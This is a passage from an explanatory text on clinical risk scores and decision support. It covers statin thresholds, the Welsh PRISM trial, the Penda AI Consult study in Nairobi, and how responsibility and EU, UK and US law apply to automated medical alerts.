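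NICE's guideline on chronic kidney disease advises GPs to refer adults to a specialist if their predicted risk of needing dialysis or a transplant within five years is above 5%. A fairly low threshold is easy to defend because a needless referral takes up a morning and causes some worry, and the patient can still discuss any treatment with the specialist. Patients whose kidney function is well below normal don't need a QRISK3 score, because NICE already considers them at high risk of cardiovascular disease and recommends offering them a statin.

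### The 2026 threshold in the United States

In March 2026 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology issued a guideline that makes statins an option for far more people. Its newer equations, called PREVENT, estimate risk over both 10 and 30 years. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *New guidelines expand use of drugs to lower cholesterol* that doctors should recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and consider it between 3% and 5%. Empirical Health's company blog post *57% of US adults recommended a statin under new guidelines* adds that treatment also becomes an option at a 30-year risk of about 10%.

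Timothy Anderson and colleagues used a national survey of 4,366 adults to estimate how new guidelines affect statin eligibility. About 87.5 million Americans aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease are now eligible, including 21.5 million who were not eligible before, according to HealthDay's *87.5 Million U.S. Adults Now Eligible for Statins Under New Guidelines* (2026). The newly eligible are younger, and their average ten-year risk is 3.1%, compared with 6.1% among those eligible under earlier guidelines.

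Much of this change comes from estimating risk over a longer period. A 38-year-old with high cholesterol may have a 2% risk over ten years and a 12% risk over thirty. Both figures can be correct, but the thirty-year one matters only if she benefits from starting treatment now rather than at 50. Anderson says that the idea that risk builds up from early in life still needs more direct evidence. In HealthDay's *More Than Half Of US Adults Should Be Offered Statins, Study Says* (2026), he calls treatment in this range a "preference-based decision" and expects many patients to ask what they can do without drugs.

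Someone with a ten-year risk of 7% would get a recommendation to take a statin in the United States, while in England she might have to ask for one. The two countries use different calculators, which may give the same person different risks, but their thresholds also reflect different judgements about how much benefit makes a daily tablet worthwhile.

### Searching the whole list in Wales

A practice can also use a score to look for patients who have not come in. The Predictive Risk Stratification Model (PRISM) uses 37 variables, including past admissions, diagnoses and how deprived the patient's area is, to estimate every registered patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. It updates the scores monthly and sorts each practice's patients into four risk groups, the highest of which is the top 0.5%.

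Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested PRISM in 32 practices in south Wales with 230,099 patients. In this stepped-wedge trial, all the practices began without PRISM, and groups of them received it in random order over about a year. The trial of default palliative care orders described earlier used the same design.

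Staff had two hours of training, a handbook, a helpdesk and two local GPs to advise them. The trainers suggested home visits, early appointments and team meetings about patients at risk, but each practice decided for itself what to do.

GPs were meant to help these patients before they reached a crisis, and so reduce admissions. But in the trial's main analysis, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. Deaths did not change. Health care cost £76 more per person per year (margin of error £46 to £106), although the software and training cost only 11p per person in the first year.

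Most patients had no admissions and a few had many, so Snooks and colleagues added one to each person's yearly admission rate and compared the logarithms, which stops a few extreme cases from dominating. The 1% increase is therefore a rise in one plus that rate. The adjusted increase in the admission rate itself was 0.005 per person per year, or one extra admission a year for every 200 people.

The choice of scale matters most for the patients PRISM was meant to help. On the logarithmic scale, admissions rose in all four groups, with the largest rise in the highest group. The table gives the results in ordinary units.

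| Risk group | Patients | Yearly admissions per person before PRISM | Adjusted change in admissions | Adjusted change in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 182,955 | 0.06 | +0.002 | +£61 |
| Next 15% | 34,311 | 0.29 | +0.053 | +£137 |
| Next 4.5% | 10,292 | 1.07 | −0.035 | +£134 (could be chance) |
| Highest 0.5% | 1,129 | 3.48 | −0.063 | +£908 (could be chance) |

In these units, admissions fell slightly in the two highest groups. Both results can be true if more of these patients were admitted once and fewer were admitted many times. The paper gives no margins of error for the changes in ordinary admissions, so they are weak evidence of a benefit. They are still a reason not to say flatly that PRISM led to more frequent hospital admissions among the sickest patients.

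It is unclear from patients' own reports whether they were better off. Their satisfaction fell slightly. Their physical health scores improved overall, but the improvement is hard to trust because the published figures show better physical health in the oldest and sickest group than in the youngest and healthiest.

### Why use of the health service may have risen

When PRISM was introduced, the Welsh government was paying practices to list the 5% of patients at highest risk, review a tenth of them and hold at least four meetings a year about their care. Practices in the trial received the money throughout but did not have to start the reviews until they had the software. The trial could therefore measure only the combined effect of the score and the paid reviews.

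How practices used the score depended largely on the payment. For *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) interviewed GPs and practice managers at 18 of the practices, most of them twice. Most practices had used PRISM for a few weeks, on fewer than 0.5% of their patients. By the second interview, only two practices were still using it after submitting their reports for payment.

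GPs mostly made small changes to patients' care, such as extra home visits or adjusted medicines. One practice prepared emergency packs of drugs for patients to use at weekends. A few put a pop-up on the patient's record so that receptionists would offer an early appointment. GPs generally did not tell patients their scores, because they feared alarming them into going to hospital. Under NICE's approach to statins, by contrast, patients hear their risk score and decide what to do about it.

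Evans and colleagues suggest several ways this could have raised admissions. A high score may have made GPs more cautious. One GP recalled inviting patients in to write care plans and then admitting some "because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Patients who got extra attention may have become more aware of how ill they were and sought emergency care. GPs may also have had less time for other patients, some of whom may then have been admitted as a result.

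The first two explanations probably account for very little of the increase, because so few patients had a review. An extra £76 for each of 230,099 people is about £17.5 million a year. If it all came from the 0.5% whom practices were paid to review, each would have cost about £15,000 more, roughly double their usual cost, but the measured increase in that group was £908. According to the table, nearly nine-tenths of the extra cost came from the 95% of patients at lower risk, and hardly any practice was using PRISM to look after them.

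Lost GP time fits that pattern better, but PRISM seems to have added too little work to have had such a wide effect. Staff logged in an average of eight times per practice during the whole trial.

It seems at least as likely that some of the increase had nothing to do with PRISM. In a stepped-wedge trial, the period with the software always comes after the period without it. The researchers followed the patients registered at the start and did not replace those who left, so the group grew older during the trial. Snooks and colleagues adjusted for season and for changes over time, as the design requires. If that adjustment fell slightly short, it would produce a small rise across nearly the whole population, which is roughly what they found.

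If the GP was right that those patients looked unwell, some of the extra admissions may also have been necessary. The trial counted every emergency admission as a bad outcome, so its results cannot show which were needless and which were timely.

### Does finding high-risk patients prevent admissions?

The argument for searching practice lists is simple:

1. A small share of patients accounts for a large share of emergency admissions.
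2. Software can identify these patients in advance.
3. Once GPs know who they are, they can prevent a good number of the admissions.

Emergency admissions are concentrated in a small part of the population, but this premise is often applied to too small a group. In England, about half of emergency admissions come from 5% of the population. In the Welsh practices before PRISM, the highest-risk 5% of patients accounted for roughly 42% of emergency admissions, but the highest-risk 0.5%, on whom the payment concentrated, accounted for only about 11%. An estimated one in five emergency admissions is avoidable. If that share applied to the highest-risk 0.5%, preventing every avoidable admission among them would have reduced total emergency admissions by about 2%.

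PRISM also identified high-risk patients reasonably well. Its area under the curve was 0.749, about the same as for similar tools, but it underestimated the risk for patients at highest risk. GPs said they already knew most of the patients on the list, though a few names surprised them.

The argument's third premise fails, at least for the kind of help these practices could give. GPs told Evans and colleagues that community nursing and social care were too limited to support the patients they reviewed, and the health service never carried out a plan to give practices more access to community teams. Several GPs thought patients in the highest-risk group were already getting all the help available, and that people at medium risk had more to gain. As in the earlier radiotherapy example, a patient's level of risk is not a measure of how far anyone can change it.

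Other studies found much the same. A review of 36 programmes, cited by Snooks and colleagues, found that giving patients at risk of admission a coordinated care plan did not reduce use of services, though satisfaction improved slightly. A study of "virtual wards", which gave people at high risk hospital-style care at home, found no fall in emergency admissions. England nevertheless committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to a scheme much like the Welsh one. More than 95% of practices joined, but a planned national evaluation never took place.

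The Welsh trial does not show whether a risk score would help if it were paired with an effective treatment. With statins, trials had shown that the drug prevents heart attacks before anyone used a calculator to decide who should take it. A service that wants to prevent admissions would do better to find an effective treatment first, and then work out which patients benefit most from it.

### AI Consult: a comment during the visit

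A newer kind of software reads the clinician's notes during the visit and comments on them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested one such tool, AI Consult, at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. The tool used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI that stronger models were already overtaking when the study ended.

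Penda had learned that the timing of advice matters. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they pressed it in only about 60% of visits. Developers then had the software comment when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tested version checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and usually responds within three seconds.

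A green tick means that the model has flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern triggers a red pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

AI Consult has no numerical action threshold. Its developers described in words what should count as red and gave the model examples. They classed missing vital signs as red but treated gaps in the patient's history more leniently, after these set off too many alerts at first. A 10% threshold for statins is easy to understand, and anyone who disagrees can argue for 5%. It is harder to tell what balance between missed errors and false alarms a set of written examples produces, and a change of model could shift that balance even if the wording stayed the same.

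Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A group of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (margin of error 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

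The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits, but by the raters' standards about half of the visits still had one. The raters were strict or inconsistent in places, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error.

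The doctors who rated the notes also did so without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer, so some of the improvement could reflect better record-keeping. Language models that rated the same kind of notes found a larger drop in treatment errors than the doctors did, and Korom and colleagues accept that this may be because clinicians had learned to write what a language model checks for. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and employed several of its authors, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

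The raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final comment on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colour was therefore informative, but a green comment did not reliably mean that the treatment was correct.

The alerts had little effect until managers pressed clinicians to act on them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as those who could not see them. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how often they left an alert in red and how they ranked against others. The share of visits left in red fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. This is the pressure to comply described earlier, and it is safe only if the alerts are right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient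 was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

The median visit took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the difference would add up to roughly 23,000 hours of clinicians' time. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool thought it improved their care, but more than a third of clinicians did not answer it.

It is still unclear whether the tool helped patients get better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of treatment quality here, since those given unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they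 had got the medicine they wanted.

Penda's safety reviews found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. They also covered the death of a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart. The software had raised several red alerts, but the clinician was in the group without the tool and could not see them. Nobody knows whether seeing them would have saved the patient. A clinic that runs such a tool without showing clinicians its alerts could still have a doctor watch for the few that suggest immediate danger and phone the clinician, though this would slightly weaken the comparison between the groups.

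## Who answers for the action: responsibility and law

A clinician in Nairobi who leaves an alert red has made her own decision, but the software's developers and her managers have influenced it. If the patient is harmed, it isn't obvious who should answer for it.

Suppose that at three in the morning, software texts a hospital's response team that a 70-year-old man's risk score has crossed the action threshold, with possible sepsis as the main reason. The team gives him a large amount of fluid, a standard early treatment for sepsis. But he has heart failure, not sepsis, and he dies after the fluid collects in his lungs. Now suppose he does have sepsis, but a ward doctor thinks he looks well and sends the team away, and he dies by morning.

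The developer chose which event to predict and which records to train the model on, and decided what to tell the hospital about the model's weaknesses. The hospital bought the model, set the threshold, chose the action, and decided whether to test the model on its own patients. The clinicians controlled the examination and the treatment.

In the first case, the team could have listened to the man's chest before giving the fluid. But the developer shares the blame if it knew that its model often flagged heart failure as sepsis and did not disclose this. So does the hospital if it sent a team that had no access to his record.

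In the second case, the software worked, so the developer has less to answer for. The doctor may have dismissed the flag carelessly, or for a good reason that turned out to be wrong. The hospital may share responsibility even if she was careless. If it set a threshold that produces 25 false alarms for each true one, it could have foreseen that tired staff would dismiss a true alarm.

### Should the clinician carry the blame alone?

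Companies that sell this kind of software usually say it gives advice. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, quote an IBM consultant who said Watson, the company's cancer treatment software, makes recommendations, not decisions. On that view, the clinician is solely to blame if a patient comes to harm, whether she followed the advice or rejected it. Smith and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", borrowing a term for a person who takes the blame for something others helped to cause.

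Smith and colleagues hold someone morally responsible for a result if she acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers meet both conditions. Nobody forces them to sell software to hospitals, and they can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes fail to notice. Clinicians are often less free. Smith and colleagues imagine a hospital that has paid for a system on NICE's advice, an insurer that expects doctors to use it, and a patient who asks for it.

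The usual reply is that the doctor in charge has the final responsibility because she has the final authority, and her job is to weigh advice and catch the mistakes in it. A consultant who acts on a junior colleague's bad suggestion can't shift the blame to the colleague, and a doctor who is free to reject a risk score seems to be in the same position.

Smith and colleagues answer that a consultant can ask the junior doctor to explain her reasoning, but often cannot question a model in the same way. Hospitals also buy the software because it is supposed to see things that doctors miss. So a doctor is at fault if she follows a wrong score or rejects a correct one, though she may be unable to tell which is which. A warning that the software can make mistakes does not shift all the responsibility to her, because the developer knows that clinicians do not always catch them.

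This answer is persuasive for a model that nobody at the bedside can question, but weak for NEWS2, which a nurse can check by adding up a few numbers.

An example in the same paper shows that doctors can sometimes catch an error without understanding the model. Researchers built a system to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In their data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The model therefore counted asthma as a sign of low risk. No hospital used it. If one had, a doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of its prediction would have ignored something she learned as a student, and the developer would have sold a system with a fault it should have found. Smith and colleagues would hold both responsible, which seems right.

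The doctor's final authority gives her some responsibility, but it does not remove anyone else's. Her share also depends on how much of that authority she can exercise in practice. If a hospital gives her too little time to read the flags, the hospital is responsible for most of what she misses, even if its policy states that she makes every decision.

Who is held liable matters even when the patient's family is compensated, which a hospital usually does on its employees' behalf. A lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and health, and a developer that never pays has little financial reason to make its product safer. Smith and colleagues want developers, hospitals and clinicians to share both the cost of mistakes and the work of preventing them. They considered regulating individual programmers the way professional bodies regulate doctors, but thought it nearly impossible to trace a bad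 recommendation to one person, so the company as a whole would have to answer for it.

Their paper focuses on developers and clinicians, but hospitals deserve more attention. In New Jersey, a hospital committee set the red band at 60 and decided whom the software would text. If that arrangement harmed a patient, the committee's choices might explain more of the harm than anything Epic or the response team did.

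### How the public assigns blame

In 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues published two experiments in *npj Digital Public Health*, with 299 and 602 participants, on how people react to a hospital after its care injures a patient. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI had been involved than when only a human doctor had.

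The second experiment compared three ways of working. In the first, the AI did the main task and the doctor had only limited oversight. In the second, the doctor reviewed or built on a result the AI had produced. In the third, called interactive, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less inclined to complain, when the doctor and the AI had worked interactively.

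The interactive arrangement resembles the earlier design in which a doctor enters her own estimate before seeing the score. An automatic summons or a default order is closer to the first arrangement. If the findings hold outside the experiment, hospitals that automate more can expect more blame when something goes wrong, even if their patients do better overall.

The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is good advice only if the collaboration is real. A hospital that advertised its doctors' involvement while they approved flags without reading them would escape blame it deserved. The experiments measured people's opinions, which are not evidence of who was at fault or how a court would rule.

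### European Union: when a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When a decision uses health data, the organisation needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. The article has no exemption for medicine, although under one legal reading mentioned earlier, patients do not have this right.

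A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it less certain that a hospital avoids Article 22 by giving a doctor the last word. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had little protection, because the agency would have owed her no explanation and the lender did not know how the score worked.

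By the same reasoning, a medical score could count as a decision if clinicians nearly always act on it. Figures on how staff respond would then be legal evidence. In NewJersey, staff did not activate the team in most high-risk stays, which would suggest that they used their own judgement. VA clinicians tried to contact the veteran in 99% of flagged cases, and a European hospital with a similar response rate would find it harder to show that its staff used their own judgement. But high compliance doesn't prove that staff followed the score without thinking, since most of the flags may have deserved a response.

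How far the judgment applies to medicine is unsettled. SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, which used them to decide on contracts, whereas many hospitals calculate their own scores and use them for care. The closest medical parallel is an outside supplier that analyses records and sends doctors a list of high-risk patients.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties match several of the conditions for a useful override described earlier, but the Act does not specify how much time a reviewer must have.

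Under the Act, medical software can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. The Act's right to an explanation of a decision covers only the listed uses, so a patient harmed by a decision based on any other high-risk medical device would have to rely on other law for an explanation.

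None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

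The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, comes closer to what Smith and colleagues want. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence.

### United Kingdom: a relaxed rule that mostly leaves out health data

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

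Hospitals gain little from the change, because the Act keeps a stricter rule for special category data, which includes health data. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data is lawful only if the patient has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind it, or if the decision meets a two-part test. It must be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract, and it must also serve a substantial public interest. Hospitals normally process records on the ground that they need them to provide care, which is not enough here. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* that the rule covers even a small amount of health data, including inferred data.

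Much therefore depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, which includes predicting a person's health from their data. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

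Another part of the same Act suggests that a chance to object isn't enough. For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a looser test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has a chance to accept, reject or influence it. A lawyer could argue that Parliament would have used the same words for hospitals if it had meant an unused cancel button to be enough.

The ICO published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. One example, in *What is ADM?*, is a system that predicts patients' risk and uses the prediction to triage them. The ICO counts this as automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations have implemented meaningful involvement inconsistently. The draft guidance shows how the regulator is likely to interpret the Act, but it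 is not binding.

### United States: device rules, discrimination and state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Its main federal controls on this software come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out for the FDA:

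- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

In guidance finalised in January 2026, the FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation (Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text). The FDA has thus accepted part of Smith and colleagues' argument, namely that a doctor who cannot check the advice in time is not much of a safeguard.

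The urgency of a decision can change how the FDA treats otherwise identical software. A program that recommends one treatment or gives one prediction fails the third criterion, which the FDA interprets as covering only software that does not direct the professional's judgement. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is a program that predicts future heart attacks and other cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event within 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

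Much remains unclear between those two cases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". Faruq and Deoras classify software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time critical, although an admission may be days away. National Law Review adds that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the agency could withdraw its leniency.

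Hospitals that receive federal funding have their own duties under a 2024 US federal rule against discrimination in health care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper tools as well as software, and does not ban the use of these characteristics outright. An American hospital that wanted to use the South London psychosis calculator, which includes ethnicity, would have to examine whether using it was unfair to black patients.

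Some states reserve certain decisions for clinicians. In California, an insurer may deny care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed professional makes that decision. Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Texas requires providers to tell patients about AI used in their care, by the date of treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. A lawyer might dispute whether the Texas rule covers a score that runs in the background, because the disclosure it refers to was written for people who interact with an AI system.

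### A summons and a referral under these rules

The table lists the most likely answers when the rules are applied to two systems. The first texts a response team when a ward patient's score reaches a threshold, as in New Jersey. The second estimates each patient's risk of dying within a year and places a default order for a palliative care referral.

| Rule | Automatic summons | Default referral |
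|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside it if the team assesses the patient before acting | May fall under it if doctors rarely look at the order |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Unclear, because the regulator's draft treats automatic triage as covered | Unclear, because a chance to cancel may not be meaningful involvement |
| AI Act | Probably high-risk as a medical device, and possibly as emergency triage | High-risk if it is a device that needs outside assessment |
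| FDA guidance | A device | Unclear, because software places the order before anyone reviews it |

In Europe, the hospital can best defend the summons by arguing that the software decides only that somebody should look at the patient, and that people make the decisions with serious effects later, at the bedside. But a team that covers a whole hospital can attend only one place at a time, so software that chooses where the team goes first also decides which patients wait.

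If that counts as solely automated triage in the UK, the hospital would need either explicit consent, which a delirious patient can't give, or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. A court would probably be reluctant to make the hospital add a slower human step to a system that may save lives. It could avoid this by holding that a visit isn't a significant decision, or that the team's assessment counts as meaningful human involvement, though neither holding is certain.

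The Duke system's six-hour pause after each alert would be harder to defend, because no clinician decides to withhold the next alert. The hospital would have to show that the pause does not make ward staff less watchful.

In the United States, the alerting system is the easier of the two to classify, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements and alerts a professional to signs of deterioration. Device regulation places duties on the developer, but it does not establish whether the hospital chose a sensible threshold.

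The hospital could argue that a palliative care referral has no significant effect on the patient because she can easily decline the visit, but that argument would fail if the referral led staff to withhold intensive care. If the effect is significant, the hospital must show that the doctor took part in the decision. A doctor who reads the patient's record and lets the order stand has taken part, unlike one who never noticed the order.

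The FDA's closest example to a default order for palliative care is software that assigns people with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a surgeon. The agency does not intend to enforce its rules against such software as long as a professional reviews the recommendation and acts on it. With a default order, the software places the order before a professional reviews it. Palliative care is also probably not the only appropriate option for everyone with a high risk of death.

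The hospital could solve most of these problems with the end-of-day confirmation suggested earlier, because an active decision by a doctor who has read the record would strengthen its legal position in all three jurisdictions. However, the summons is too urgent to wait for that confirmation.

None of these rules fully settles who should compensate the family of the man who died after the team gave him fluid. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether the clinicians and the hospital took reasonable care. It is still unclear how much weight a court would give a well-tested score as evidence for a doctor who followed it or against one who did not.
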